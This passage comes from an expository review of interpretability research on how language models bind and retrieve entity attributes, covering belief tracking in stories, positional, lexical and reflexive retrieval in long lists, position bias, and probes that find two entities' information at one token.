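They call these results preliminary because BigToM lacks the matched pairs that the other experiments need. The subspaces also differed substantially between the datasets, even where they seemed to encode the same thing. A subspace found in one kind of story may therefore be of little use for monitoring beliefs in another. Dai and colleagues had similar difficulty predicting one domain's indices from another's.

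Experiments on Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct also supported the three lookbacks, although they replaced whole vectors without searching for subspaces. In stories with three characters, objects and states, all three models could answer when the characters did not see each other, and Qwen used the same binding and answer lookbacks. But none of the models consistently solved the version with visibility statements, so the visibility lookback has support only in stories about two characters.

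### Separating beliefs from reality

A text may also state a character's belief outright, so that it need not be inferred from what the character saw. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, compared these asserted beliefs with derived ones. "Anna believes the cup is blue" asserts a belief. For a derived belief, Anna paints a cup blue, Ben paints it red, and Carol sees only Anna paint it, so Carol should think the cup is blue.

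Derived beliefs depended on visibility, as the lookback account predicts. When Steele and colleagues changed which painter Carol saw, three models from the Qwen and Mistral families switched their answer to the other color 98.5–99.5% of the time. When the text stated a belief outright, adding a sentence about visibility left 95–100% of answers unchanged. This test changed only the text, so it does not locate the visibility lookback inside these models.

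Asserted and derived beliefs largely share a representation. Steele and colleagues trained a subspace so that swapping it between texts would change an asserted color, then tested whether swapping it also changed a derived color. They also trained a subspace on derived colors and tested it on asserted ones. In base models, which have had no instruction tuning, each subspace controlled the other kind of belief 74–97% as well as the kind it was trained on.

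They then used texts that gave both a belief and a fact, such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." A subspace that controlled the answer about Anna's belief controlled the answer about reality almost as well. The subspace therefore seems to hold a color without marking it as believed or real. A probe could classify each color as believed or real from the color tokens, with perfect accuracy in one model, but the swap did not seem to control this distinction.

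The choice between belief and reality happens at the last token. Steele and colleagues took a small subspace of that token's vector from a text about someone's belief and copied it into a question that would normally get the real color as its answer. The answer changed to the believed color. The two texts involved different objects and colors, and the answer was always a color from the question's own text, so the copied subspace selected a point of view without bringing in a color. A separate subspace switched answers from belief to reality. Removing the belief subspace from OLMo-2-7B lowered its accuracy on belief questions from 96% to 0%, while removing a random subspace of the same size had almost no effect.

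This selector may be related to the pointer in a lookback, because both sit at the last token and determine what the model retrieves. Steele and colleagues say that showing that they are the same would require tests on the queries and keys, which they did not run. They also used short templates with a small set of colors.

### Symbol lookup or theory of mind?

A skeptic could accept all these results and still deny that they have anything to do with theory of mind. The binding and answer lookbacks could work the same way if Bob and Carla were replaced by two numbered machines. The prompt explains when a character forms a belief, and the story states who can observe whom, so the model only has to match codes and copy a word.

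Prakash and colleagues claim little more than this about the mechanism, and they warn against taking their findings as evidence of conscious reasoning, sentience or moral agency. But a model that looks up the answer may still be tracking beliefs, since any system that tracks who knows what must store and retrieve that information. The interventions also rule out some shallow explanations. For example, a model that chose the drink most often associated with a cup would not switch to "beer" when only the order codes changed.

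CausalToM mostly leaves out the harder part of theory of mind, which is inferring what someone knows from an ordinary description of events. Small changes to a story can expose models that do this badly. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes both sides of the older debate about theory of mind in language models. Michal Kosinski tested GPT-4 on 40 newly written false-belief tasks, and it solved about as many as six-year-olds do. Tomer Ullman took a standard story about a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and made the bag transparent. The character could then see the popcorn, but GPT-3.5 often still attributed a false belief to them. Every container in the CausalToM example is opaque, so a model could answer correctly without knowing why that matters.

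Steele and colleagues show that a test can easily overstate this ability. They asked a model with 3 billion parameters what one character thinks another believes. It scored 94% when the text mentioned only one color, which it could copy, but 28% when the text mentioned two. On their simpler task about which painter someone saw, three models with about 3 billion parameters were unreliable or depended on the order of events, while three with 7 billion solved it in either order. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 made no errors.

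The broadest recent test of open models on a classic false-belief task gives more support to the skeptic. Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, gave 41 models 192 short passages in which someone moves an object while its owner is either present or absent. Each passage ended with an unfinished sentence such as "John thinks the book is in the", and they compared the probabilities each model assigned to the two locations. Only 14 models responded reliably to whether the owner had seen the move. Average accuracy was 56.4%, compared with 50% for guessing. The best models reached 74.5%, still below the 82.7% for people. Accuracy rose by about 8 percentage points for each tenfold increase in parameter count.

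Some of the models' answers depended on the verb. They were more likely to choose the object's old location after "John thinks the book is in the" than after "John looks for the book in the", whether or not John had seen the move. People showed the same bias to about the same degree. Trott and colleagues suggest that "thinks" is itself a cue that a belief is false, which a model could learn from text without following the story. What the owner had seen affected people's answers considerably more than any model's.

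These results are compatible with the evidence for lookbacks, which comes from models that had already passed an easier test. The main sample had no model as large as Llama-3-70B and excluded the leading closed models, so it provides little evidence about what the strongest current systems can do. The tasks also measure partly different abilities. OLMo-2-13B was among the best models on the passages, but its instruction-tuned version scored 52% on CausalToM without visibility statements and 36% with them. Trott and colleagues also note that even people use other abilities in false-belief tasks.

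In *On Emergent Social World Models*, Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026) tested 48 open models on 22 theory-of-mind datasets and 16 datasets about pragmatics, or what speakers mean beyond their literal words. Accuracy on the two was correlated (r = 0.68). Theory-of-mind scores also predicted pragmatics scores better than two general language tests did, even after controlling for model size and fine-tuning. They see this as suggestive evidence that models reuse representations of mental states across tasks. General reasoning ability could also explain part of the correlation, and the two language tests are a limited control for it.

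## Three ways of retrieving a bound item in long lists

The stories about beliefs had only two or three characters, and the evidence for retrieval by order was weaker in the boxes task, which had seven boxes. In *Mixing Mechanisms* (2026), Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger tested lists of up to 20 groups and found that models also retrieve items in two other ways.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues wrote ten tasks in which the question names every item in one group except the answer. A group is a set of items that belong together, such as Ann and ale in "Ann loves ale". Most of the tasks have groups of three, as in "John performed rock music on the piano". The researchers ran two of the tasks on nine instruction-tuned models from the Gemma-2, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters, and all ten on Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B.

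### Position, word and direct pointer

Suppose a model is told that Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and is then asked what Tim loves. In all three mechanisms, the last token holds a pointer that leads to the answer's token, as in a lookback. The mechanisms differ in what the pointer contains.

| Mechanism | Pointer at the last token | Where it leads |
|---|---|---|
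| Positional | "fourth" | The food or drink in the fourth group |
| Lexical | "Tim" | The food or drink in Tim's group |
| Reflexive | "tea" | The token "tea" itself |

The causal mask explains why the reflexive mechanism might be useful, even though it looks circular for a model to search for "tea" when it already has it. Suppose the question is "Who loves tea?" Lexical retrieval would need the token "Tim" to carry "tea" as its address, but the mask prevents this because "tea" comes after "Tim". The positional mechanism avoids this problem because the position "fourth" doesn't depend on what Tim loves.

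Information can still flow forward, from "Tim" to "tea", and the reflexive mechanism uses this route:

1. While the model reads the list, a pointer that identifies "Tim" moves from "Tim" to "tea".
2. The "tea" in the question attends to the "tea" in the list and picks up the pointer.
3. The pointer moves on to the last token.
4. There it matches the token "Tim" in the list, and an attention head copies the name into the answer.

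The mask rules out lexical retrieval for this question, but it doesn't force the model to use a pointer. The token "tea" could carry the name "Tim" to the end, with no second search. Distinguishing between these two possibilities requires a separate experiment.

### One replacement, three predictions

In an ordinary run, all three pointers lead to the same word, so the answer doesn't reveal which one the model used. Gur-Arieh and colleagues separated them with pairs of texts like these:

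| | Original text | Counterfactual text |
|---|---|---|
| First group | Ann, ale | Joe, ale |
| Second group | Joe, jam | Ann, pie |
| Third group | Pete, pie | Pete, jam |
| Fourth group | Tim, tea | Tim, tea |
| Question | What does Tim love? | What does Ann love? |
| Right answer | tea | pie |

They replaced the last token's residual stream vector in the original run with the one from the counterfactual run, at the last layer before the model retrieves the answer (layer 18 in Gemma-2-2B). At that point the vector should contain pointers but not yet the word "pie".

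The counterfactual question is about Ann, who is second in that text and loves pie. Each pointer leads somewhere else in the original:

- The positional pointer, "second", leads to Joe's group, so the answer is "jam".
- The lexical pointer, "Ann", leads to Ann's group, so the answer is "ale".
- The reflexive pointer, "pie", leads to the same word in Pete's group, so the answer is "pie".

If the replacement had no effect, the model would still answer "tea". In the longer lists, the positions of the three predicted answers varied independently, so a preference for early or late items could not be mistaken for one of the mechanisms. Gur-Arieh and colleagues labeled an answer "mixed" if none of the three mechanisms predicted it.

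### Lists of twenty groups

With 20 groups, the positional mechanism almost entirely determined the answer when the pointer led to the first or last group. In the middle of the list, it accounted for only about 20% of answers, which is still four times the rate expected from random guessing among 20 items. Many of the mixed answers also came from groups near the one the pointer specified, and such answers became rarer with distance from it. A pointer to the tenth group, for example, might produce an answer from the ninth or the twelfth. The model therefore has some information about position in the middle of the list, but it is too imprecise to pick out one group.

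The lexical and reflexive mechanisms accounted for many of the other answers. How much the model relied on each depended on the answer's position in its group. It relied mainly on the reflexive mechanism when the answer came first, as expected from the causal mask, and on the lexical mechanism when the answer came last. When the answer was the second of three items, the model used both. The pattern was similar in all nine models, and persisted in Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B when Gur-Arieh and colleagues chose the wording of each group at random from 12 variants. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) also found that position predicts Gemma-2-2B's answers well at the ends of a list but much less well in the middle.

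A model with a blurred position code can still answer correctly, because the pointers normally lead to the same item. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues designed the texts so that the positional pointer led to the same item as one of the other two, the model consistently gave that item. The lexical or reflexive pointer can then pick out the right group from several neighboring ones.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B on lists of every length from 3 to 20 groups. As they added groups, the positional mechanism stayed effective at both ends of the list, but its share in the middle declined. Lists of two or three groups have little or no middle, which explains why experiments with them had found only the positional mechanism.

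Longer lists also contain more tokens, which could have caused the decline. To check this, Gur-Arieh and colleagues added filler sentences to the shorter lists until they had as many tokens as a list of 20 groups. The filler barely changed the results, so at these lengths the number of groups matters much more than the number of tokens.

Probes suggest that the model encodes middle positions less distinctly. A linear classifier could easily identify the first and last groups from the model's activations, but it often confused groups in the middle, and did so more often in longer lists.

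Zhou (2026), in *The Geometry of Contextual Relations*, offers a geometric account of this confusion. Zhou measured how the last token's vector changes when a question switches from one fact in a list to another, and averaged the change over many lists. Adding this average to a question about a new list of four facts made Qwen2.5-7B answer from the intended fact 84% of the time, Gemma-3-4B 54%, and Llama-3.1-8B 36%. Adding random directions almost never worked. Each place in the list thus seems to have its own location in activation space, shared by different texts.

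According to Zhou, these addresses crowd together in the middle of a list. Suppose that the model reads from whichever address is nearest, and that random noise with standard deviation σ shifts the pointer in every direction. If the closest competing address is at distance d, then

P(right fact) ≤ Φ(d / 2σ)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. With d = 4σ, the model could be right up to 98% of the time. With d = σ, the limit is 69%, even before counting errors toward other addresses. The same amount of noise would therefore do little harm at the start of the list and a lot in the middle.

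### Pointer or finished answer?

The experiment with "jam", "ale" and "pie" leaves doubt about the reflexive mechanism. "Pie" is the right answer to the counterfactual text, so the model would also output "pie" if the transplanted vector already contained the answer.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues therefore changed the counterfactual so that its answer was missing from the original text. In the example, Ann would love cod instead of pie. A vector containing the answer itself should make the model output "cod", while a pointer to "cod" should fail because the original text has no matching token. Gemma-2-2B did not output "cod".

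The model might instead have failed to output "cod" because something in it suppresses words that don't appear in the text. Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested this by making the replacement one layer later, when the model has already retrieved the answer. This time the model did output the absent word, so it can produce such a word after retrieval. What it carried one layer earlier must therefore have been something that still needed a match in the text.

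Another test kept the reflexive answer in the original text but stopped the last token from attending to it. The model then stopped giving that answer. Making both the replacement and the block one layer later led the model to give the answer every time. Suppression of missing words cannot explain this result, because the word remained in the text.

They applied the same reasoning to the lexical mechanism by replacing Ann in the counterfactual with a name that doesn't appear in the original, such as Max. The lexical pointer then had nothing to match, so the model relied on position instead, and its answers were scattered around the place that the positional pointer specified.

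Blocking attention also showed where the pointers come from. Under the reflexive account, when the answer comes first in its group, the queried item must get a pointer from its earlier mention in the list. Gur-Arieh and colleagues blocked this step in layers 8 to 12 of Gemma-2-2B by stopping the item in the question from attending to the same item in the list and to the token after it. Accuracy fell to 6%. For questions whose answer comes after the queried item, they stopped the item in the question from attending to any of the listed items, in every layer, and accuracy was still 90%. A lexical pointer consists of the queried word, which is already in the question, so the model does not need to get it from the list.

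Swapping the reflexive information between listed items changed the answer in earlier layers (6 to 12) than swapping positional or lexical information did (12 to 19). This fits a mechanism that must fetch its pointer before using it.

These experiments infer a match between a pointer and an address from the model's answers. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, examined the queries and keys themselves. They compared keys k₊ that match a query q in one feature with keys k₋ that differ from it in that feature, and kept everything else the same:

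ΔC = average of q k₊ᵀ − average of q k₋ᵀ

The main directions of this matrix show where the feature acts in the query and key to raise the attention score. In Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B, the method located small subspaces for the binding features that Gur-Arieh and colleagues had described.

### A formula for the mixture

Gur-Arieh and colleagues combined the three mechanisms in a formula that predicts how likely the model is to give each item in the list. Let i_P, i_L and i_R be the groups to which the positional, lexical and reflexive pointers lead. The item in group i gets the score

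Yᵢ = w_pos · N(i | i_P, σ(i_P)²) + w_lex[i_L] · 1{i = i_L} + w_ref[i_R] · 1{i = i_R}

and softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

The first term is a bell curve centered on the positional group, so neighboring groups also get part of the score. The weight w_pos sets its strength, and its width depends on the place in a list of n groups:

σ(i_P) = α(i_P/n)² + β(i_P/n) + γ

The other two terms each raise the score of only one item. The lexical term includes the expression 1{i = i_L}, which equals 1 for the lexical group and 0 for all others, and the reflexive term works the same way. The weights of both terms can vary with position in the list.

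In the example with four groups, the replacement gives i_P = 2, i_L = 1 and i_R = 3. The scores are then

Y(ale) = w_pos · N(1 | 2, σ²) + w_lex[1]

Y(jam) = w_pos · N(2 | 2, σ²)

Y(pie) = w_pos · N(3 | 2, σ²) + w_ref[3]

Y(tea) = w_pos · N(4 | 2, σ²)

The bell curve peaks at "jam". It is lower at "ale" and "pie", but each of those also gets a spike. A narrow curve with a large w_pos favors "jam", while a wide curve gives the spikes more influence.

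To fit the formula, Gur-Arieh and colleagues used lists of 20 groups and all 20 × 20 × 20 = 8,000 combinations of i_P, i_L and i_R. For each combination, they ran 150 interventions and averaged the model's probabilities for the 20 candidate answers. They fitted the weights on 70% of the combinations and split the rest between validation and testing.

They scored the fit with Jensen–Shannon similarity. For a predicted distribution p and a measured distribution q with average m = (p + q)/2, it is

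JSS = 1 − ½ KL(p ‖ m) − ½ KL(q ‖ m)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another, here with base-2 logarithms. Identical distributions score 1, and distributions with no overlap score 0. The table gives the results for Gemma-2-2B on the music task, by the answer's place in its group.

| Version of the formula | Answer first | Answer second | Answer third |
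|---|---|---|---|
| All three terms | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Measured position curve instead of a bell curve | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Spike instead of a bell curve for position | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| No positional term | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| No lexical term | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| No reflexive term | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Bell curve for position only | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| All probability on the positional group | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
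| Equal probability for all groups | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

The full formula averages 0.95. Gur-Arieh and colleagues represent the earlier view by putting all the probability on the positional group, which averages 0.44, slightly worse than a uniform guess at 0.50. This version scores so badly partly because it allows no near misses. A bell curve alone averages about 0.76, so much of the improvement comes from treating position as imprecise, and the rest comes from the two other mechanisms.

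Removing the lexical or reflexive term worsens the fit most in the cases the intervention results predict. Without the lexical term, the fit hardly changes when the answer comes first in its group but falls to 0.75 when it comes third. Without the reflexive term, the pattern is reversed. When the answer comes second, the fitted bell curve is narrow at the start of the list, widens in the middle and narrows again toward the end. On a sports task, and for Qwen2.5-7B on both tasks, the full formula scored between 0.92 and 0.95.

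The formula predicts how the model divides its probability among the listed items after an intervention, averaged over many texts. Its weights come from the same model and task that it has to predict. Because it simply adds the three terms, it leaves out some interactions between the mechanisms. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that when the lexical and positional groups were close together, the lexical item's score rose and the positional item's fell. When the lexical and reflexive groups were close, the reflexive pointer weakened the lexical one. The formula's high scores suggest that these interactions matter little on average.

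### Models that depend less on position

All nine models in these experiments apply rotary encoding in every layer, but many newer models don't apply it uniformly. Enouen and Galhotra (2026), in *Shifting Mechanisms*, repeated the test with 20 groups on 22 models. Thirteen of these use rotary encoding uniformly, and the other nine vary it between layers, for example by rotating at different speeds or leaving it out of some layers.

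They divided the share of positional answers by the combined share of lexical and reflexive ones. The ratio ranged from 0.59 to 1.85 in the uniform models and from 0.28 to 0.53 in the others. Position was the most common of the three mechanisms in every uniform model and in none of the others. The ratio excludes answers that fit none of the three, which made up 43% of answers in Qwen3-1.7B. If many of those are near misses, as in Gur-Arieh and colleagues' results, the ratio understates the role of position.

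The model families also differ in size and training data, so Enouen and Galhotra compared three models of 665 million parameters that differed only in how they handled attention and position. The first used rotary encoding and unrestricted attention in every layer. The second restricted attention in half of its layers to the nearest 128 tokens. The third had the same restriction and no positional encoding in its unrestricted layers. On the boxes task, the ratios were 0.30, 0.40 and 0.14. Restricting attention did not reduce the use of position unless the unrestricted layers also had no positional encoding.

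A probe for each item's place in the list was right 95% of the time in the first model, 92% in the second and 83% in the third. A probe for the object paired with each box was right about 99% of the time in all three. Enouen and Galhotra suggest that the third model has trouble forming ordering IDs because the layers that receive positional information see only a small part of the text. The probe results fit this explanation but don't test whether the weaker ordering IDs cause the change in mechanism.

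### Filler text and the neglected middle of long inputs

Real documents rarely list facts one after another, so Gur-Arieh and colleagues made the boxes task more natural by inserting sentences with nothing to bind, such as "this is a known fact", between the groups. They tested Gemma-2-2B with up to 500 tokens of this filler between groups, or about 10,000 tokens in total.

The mixture of mechanisms changed little even when the text was ten times as long. With more filler, the lexical mechanism weakened, and positional and mixed answers became slightly more common. The position code also became less precise. At 10,000 tokens, it carried almost no information about the first half of the list, apart from the first group, but it remained stronger in the second half.

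Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that this might explain why models miss information in the middle of long inputs, an effect known as "lost in the middle". If the lexical mechanism weakens while the position code becomes noisier, items in the middle should be the hardest to retrieve. In the best-known demonstration of the effect, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell by more than 20 points when the document with the answer was in the middle of the input.

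So far, the evidence for this link is that two patterns look alike. The filler experiment measured which mechanism determined the answer after a replacement, not how often the model made mistakes at each place in an ordinary run. It also covered only one small model and one task. At 10,000 tokens, the position code was weak from the second group to the halfway point, a range that doesn't quite match the middle of the list. A direct test would sharpen the position code for the middle groups and check whether this improves their accuracy. The error pattern may also depend on what follows the list, since *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models* found an advantage for early items but none for late ones when filler separated the list from the question.

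Other explanations don't involve binding. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (Chowdhury, 2026) derives mathematically that the first and last tokens have the most influence on the output even before training. The causal mask favors the start of the text, and residual connections, which carry each token's own vector forward, favor the end. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues, 2026) also attributes the effect to the architecture, but includes positional encoding as a third factor. *Lost in the Middle* (Salvatore, Wang and Zhang, 2025) traces it to training. In its experiments, training on tasks that required long-term recall produced an advantage for early items, training on tasks that required recent information produced an advantage for late items, and training on both produced the dip in the middle. These accounts could be compatible with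 a noisy position code, since a general disadvantage for middle tokens might make their codes noisy.

Enouen and Galhotra found that relying less on position codes helps models on some long-text tasks and hurts them on others. On RULER, a set of 13 long-context tests, the small model that relied least on position scored 58, compared with 47 for the one with ordinary rotary encoding. It was much better at finding several relevant items at once. But when it had to pick one of four similar keys, each made of four words with two in common, it was right 57% of the time, compared with 85% for the ordinary model. These scores don't distinguish between items in the middle of the text and items at the ends, so they don't directly test whether noisy position codes cause most failures in long texts.

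The effect of position is now small in large models. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, placed the document with the answer at five different points among 20 documents. In English, the gap in accuracy between the best and worst placement was 6.8 points for Qwen3-1.7B, 2.7 for DeepSeek-V4 and 2.1 for GPT-5.2, all without extended reasoning. Most models still did better when the document was at either end than in the middle. When DeepSeek's models reasoned at length before answering, their accuracy became more even across positions.

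Li and colleagues also examined 65 questions on which DeepSeek-V3.2 did better with reasoning than without it. Without reasoning, the model failed to resolve a conflict between documents in 38% of these cases and did not cite the most relevant document in another 28%. Both errors involve judging what the documents say, so a more precise position code would not obviously prevent them.

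## Whether one token can carry bindings for two entities

Most accounts of list retrieval treat each token as belonging to one entity. In "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam", for example, "ale" would carry Ann's tag and "jam" would carry Joe's. The transformer architecture doesn't require this. When the model reads the part about Joe, attention can bring information about Ann to his tokens. Those tokens could then hold facts about both people, and the model would need some way to track which fact belongs to whom.

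Bogdan and Lindsey (2026) tested whether one token can carry bindings for two entities, mainly in Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. They first used a new kind of probe to identify what information a token contains, then ran interventions to see which parts of it the model uses.

### A probe with several slots

Bogdan and Lindsey used texts that describe eight characters in turn, each with one of 15 possible traits. The descriptions suggest the trait indirectly. Victoria, for example, keeps going over conversations long after they have ended. They collected layer 45 activations at four period tokens in each description, giving 32 vectors per text.

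An ordinary probe for traits gives one answer per vector, so it cannot report that a token represents Victoria as analytical and the character before her as brave. The multi-slot probe has K classifiers, called slots, which all tokens and characters share. For each character, a router determines how much each slot counts at a given token. The combined prediction for character e at token t is

prediction(e, t) = Σₖ πₖ(e, t) · fₖ(hₜ)

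Here hₜ is the activation at token t, fₖ(hₜ) gives slot k's scores for the 15 traits, and πₖ(e, t) is the router's weight on that slot for character e at token t. For each character and token, the weights sum to one across slots. With two slots, the router could use the first for Victoria and the second for the character before her, and so get two different traits from the same vector.

The table gives the probe's accuracy across all characters and tokens. Guessing would score 6.7%.

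| Model | 1 slot | 2 slots | 3 slots | 4 slots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 29.7% | 47.0% | 54.2% | 56.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 29.7% | 46.6% | 51.0% | 51.0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 28.7% | 44.1% | 49.7% | 50.3% |

These figures look low because they include characters from much earlier in the text. If the average covers every character introduced so far, a probe that always identified the current character's trait and guessed the others would score about 27%. One that also identified the previous character's trait would score about 46%. The first two columns are close to these values, so two slots recover roughly what we would expect if each token represented the current and previous characters.

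The routers used one slot, the current-entity slot, for the trait of the character being described, and another, the prior-entity slot, for the trait of the character before. The weights of the two classifiers had a correlation of 0.11, so the directions for "this character is tall" and "the previous character is tall" are nearly orthogonal. Accuracy dropped quickly for characters further back, except for the first one in the text, whose trait remained readable throughout.

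Sharing classifiers between tokens could have created this pattern artificially, so Bogdan and Lindsey trained a separate classifier for every combination of token and character, with no slots or routers. These classifiers were 50.3% accurate overall and again did well on the current character, fairly well on the previous one and poorly on most others. The two main slots also appeared when a user and an assistant took turns describing characters, though the additional slots varied between models and formats.

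### When the model uses the second slot

Bogdan and Lindsey tested whether later layers use the copy of Alice's trait on Bob's tokens, with four questions about short lists of six characters. In one list, Alice is tall, Bob is cool, Carol is funny, and David is brave, in that order. Each test used 200 lists.

The first question was who came after Alice. In the source text, Alice and Carol had traded places, so David, rather than Bob, came after Alice. Bogdan and Lindsey copied the activations at Bob's and David's sentences, which had the same words in both texts, from the source text into the original. The model's preference shifted from Bob toward David. Copying only the keys had a larger effect than copying only the values. This fits a search in which the model finds a token whose key encodes that the previous character was Alice, then retrieves the name there.

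The second question was whether any neighbors in the list had opposite traits. An interchange intervention would not work here, because activations from a text with a conflict might already contain the conclusion that there was one. Bogdan and Lindsey instead used averages from 1,000 lists. Let v(x) be the average activation at a trait token when the previous character has trait x. To make Bob's tokens represent a conflict with Alice, they added

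Δ = λ [v(opposite of Bob's trait) − v(Alice's trait)]

at the word "cool", with λ = 0.1. This replaces "the previous character is tall" with "the previous character is uncool" and leaves the words of the list alone. The model became more likely to report a conflict, and less likely when they reversed the vector. The effect appeared when they added the vector to the inputs of the MLPs, but not when they added it to the keys and values. The comparison therefore seems to happen at Bob's own tokens, where the MLPs combine his trait with Alice's.

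For the other two questions, the model did not use the copy. One asked whether anyone in the list was tall. Alice was tall in the source text and funny in the original. Copying the activations at Alice's tokens from the source made the model more likely to say yes, but copying those at Bob's had almost no effect. The last question asked for the name of the tall character, and the source text swapped Alice's and Carol's traits. Copying the activations at Alice's and Carol's sentences changed the answer, while copying those at Bob's and David's did not.

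A probe could have decoded the answers to both questions from Bob's tokens, but whether a model uses that information can depend on the question. The tokens affect the answer when the question is about the relation between two neighbors, but not when it is about one character alone. A single intervention that fails to change an answer therefore does not show that the prior-entity slot is useless.

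Leaving the slot out of ordinary retrieval may prevent errors. If a head searching for "tall" also matched the copy of Alice's trait on Bob's tokens, it could return Bob's name instead of Alice's. Keeping the two slots in nearly orthogonal directions lets a head read one without the other.

The negative results are more conclusive than the positive one about who came after Alice. In the positive test, Bogdan and Lindsey copied whole vectors, so the answer could have changed because of anything Bob's and David's tokens contained about earlier characters, not only the directions the probe found. The probe had also read traits, whereas this question depends on names. When copying a whole vector has no effect, however, no part of it can have been responsible for the answer in that run. The slot could still be a backup that matters only when the information on Alice's own tokens is missing, as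 some heads in the boxes task seem to be. Erasing Alice's trait from her own tokens and then copying Bob's tokens would test this.

### Information that is present but not used

Bogdan and Lindsey compare their results to blindsight, a condition in which people respond to objects that they report not seeing. In an experiment outside their main tests, they asked a model to recite the whole list while they changed the prior-entity directions, and it still recited the original list. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Bogdan and Lindsey co-wrote, later presented evidence that models have a privileged set of representations available for report, on top of much more automatic processing. If the prior-entity slot lies outside this set, that could explain why the model does not recite the slot's contents. The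 analogy is imperfect, though, because "Who came after Alice?" also asks for a report, and the model does seem to answer it with information from the next character's tokens.

A token can also carry two values for the same entity. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026) used texts in which, for example, a cup is blue in reality but green in a painting. Each text then mentions the object once more, without a color. At this last mention in Qwen2.5-3B, a probe identified the real color with 96% accuracy and the painted one with 94%, compared with 25% for guessing.

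These numbers alone do not show that the colors were bound to the cup, because the probe may only be detecting which colors the text mentioned. When the text also gave a second object a real and a painted color, the probe could read that object's colors at "cup" almost as well. The cup's own colors had an advantage of only 7 percentage points, which disappeared after about 16 sentences of filler. Steele and colleagues conclude that the model retrieves the binding from the earlier text when needed, rather than keeping it at this token.

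They also found that a model can use one color in two separate ways. In another task, a rule assigned blue and green objects to Anna and red and brown ones to Ben. In Qwen2.5-3B, changing one trained subspace always switched the reported color but never the person the model chose. Changing a second subspace always switched the person, and switched the reported color 32% of the time. The separation was less clean in Falcon3-3B, where changing the first subspace, the one for color, also switched the person 49% of the time. An intervention that changes the attribute a model reports may therefore not change what the model infers from that attribute.

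The models in those experiments could answer correctly, but Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026), in *Legible Failures*, looked at cases where models could not. They gave 16 models a list of eight names with a task for each, then 64 random tokens, then a question about one name's task. Fourteen models made enough mistakes to analyze. When these were wrong, a probe on the last token still picked the right task about 32% of the time on average, compared with 12.5% for choosing one of the eight listed tasks at random. The probe's answer tended to change when only the name in the question changed, so it was not just picking a recent or prominent task.

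Ravulapalli and colleagues then shifted the last token's activation away from the model's answer and toward the probe's, without using the correct answer. In a version with six pairs, this raised accuracy in all eight models tested, by 16.8 percentage points on average. It also made between 3% and 36% of the previously correct answers wrong. Adding random vectors of the same length corrected far fewer errors. In a separate run with a fixed procedure, the method corrected at most 19% of errors in four small models. Even where the method works, it doesn't show that the model would otherwise have used the correct binding, because the probe decodes an answer from the activation and the added vector directly favors that answer.

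A token can play a part in retrieval even when a probe cannot find the attribute there. In "Alice is tall", the causal mask keeps "tall" out of the vector at "Alice". But as *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models* points out, that vector can still hold an address that a later token links to "tall".

### Two bindings that share one object

Bogdan and Lindsey next looked for sentences that would force a model to store two bindings at one token. Their example was "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food. Bob prepares and Alice consumes drinks." The model then had to complete a sentence such as "Alice is the one who prepares". Both names and both verbs come before "food", so their vectors cannot contain it. The model can first link the object to either person at the word "food" itself.

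The example is hard in the same way as the green square and the blue circle. Each object goes with the same two names and the same two verbs, so adding up their vectors gives

food: Alice + prepares + Bob + consumes

drinks: Bob + prepares + Alice + consumes

These sums are equal. Tensor products would keep the objects apart by combining each name with its verb before adding:

food: Alice ⊗ prepares + Bob ⊗ consumes

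drinks: Bob ⊗ prepares + Alice ⊗ consumes

The grid of entities and relations that Dai and colleagues found would have trouble representing an object bound to two entities if each object could occupy only one point. If Alice and Bob are entities 1 and 2, and "prepares" and "consumes" are relations 1 and 2, then food that Alice prepares and Bob consumes belongs in cells (1, 1) and (2, 2). Drinks that Bob prepares and Alice consumes belong in cells (2, 1) and (1, 2). Both pairs have the midpoint (1.5, 1.5), so averaging the cells would make food and drinks indistinguishable. In Dai and colleagues' main texts, each attribute filled only one cell.

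Bogdan and Lindsey wrote 100 versions of the sentences, with four questions for each, and compared them with two controls. In the separated form, each fact had its own sentence, as in "Alice prepares food. Bob consumes food." In the flipped form, the object came first, as in "Food is prepared by Alice and consumed by Bob." The model can then store one fact at "Alice" and the other at "Bob", even though the sentence has two people and one object.

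Random guessing between the two objects would score 50%, but a score well above this doesn't prove that a model stores both bindings. Suppose that "food" carries only the link to Alice preparing it, and "drinks" only the link to Bob preparing them. The model would get both questions about preparing right and could guess on the two about consuming:

(1 + 1 + ½ + ½) / 4 = 75%

Qwen3-32B, the smallest model in the test, scored barely above 50%. Much larger open models, including Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct, DeepSeek-R1 and GLM-4.7, also often answered wrongly. Within each family, the more capable models did better. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, then recent frontier models, succeeded most consistently. Most models were nearly perfect on the separated form and did much better on the flipped form than on the original.

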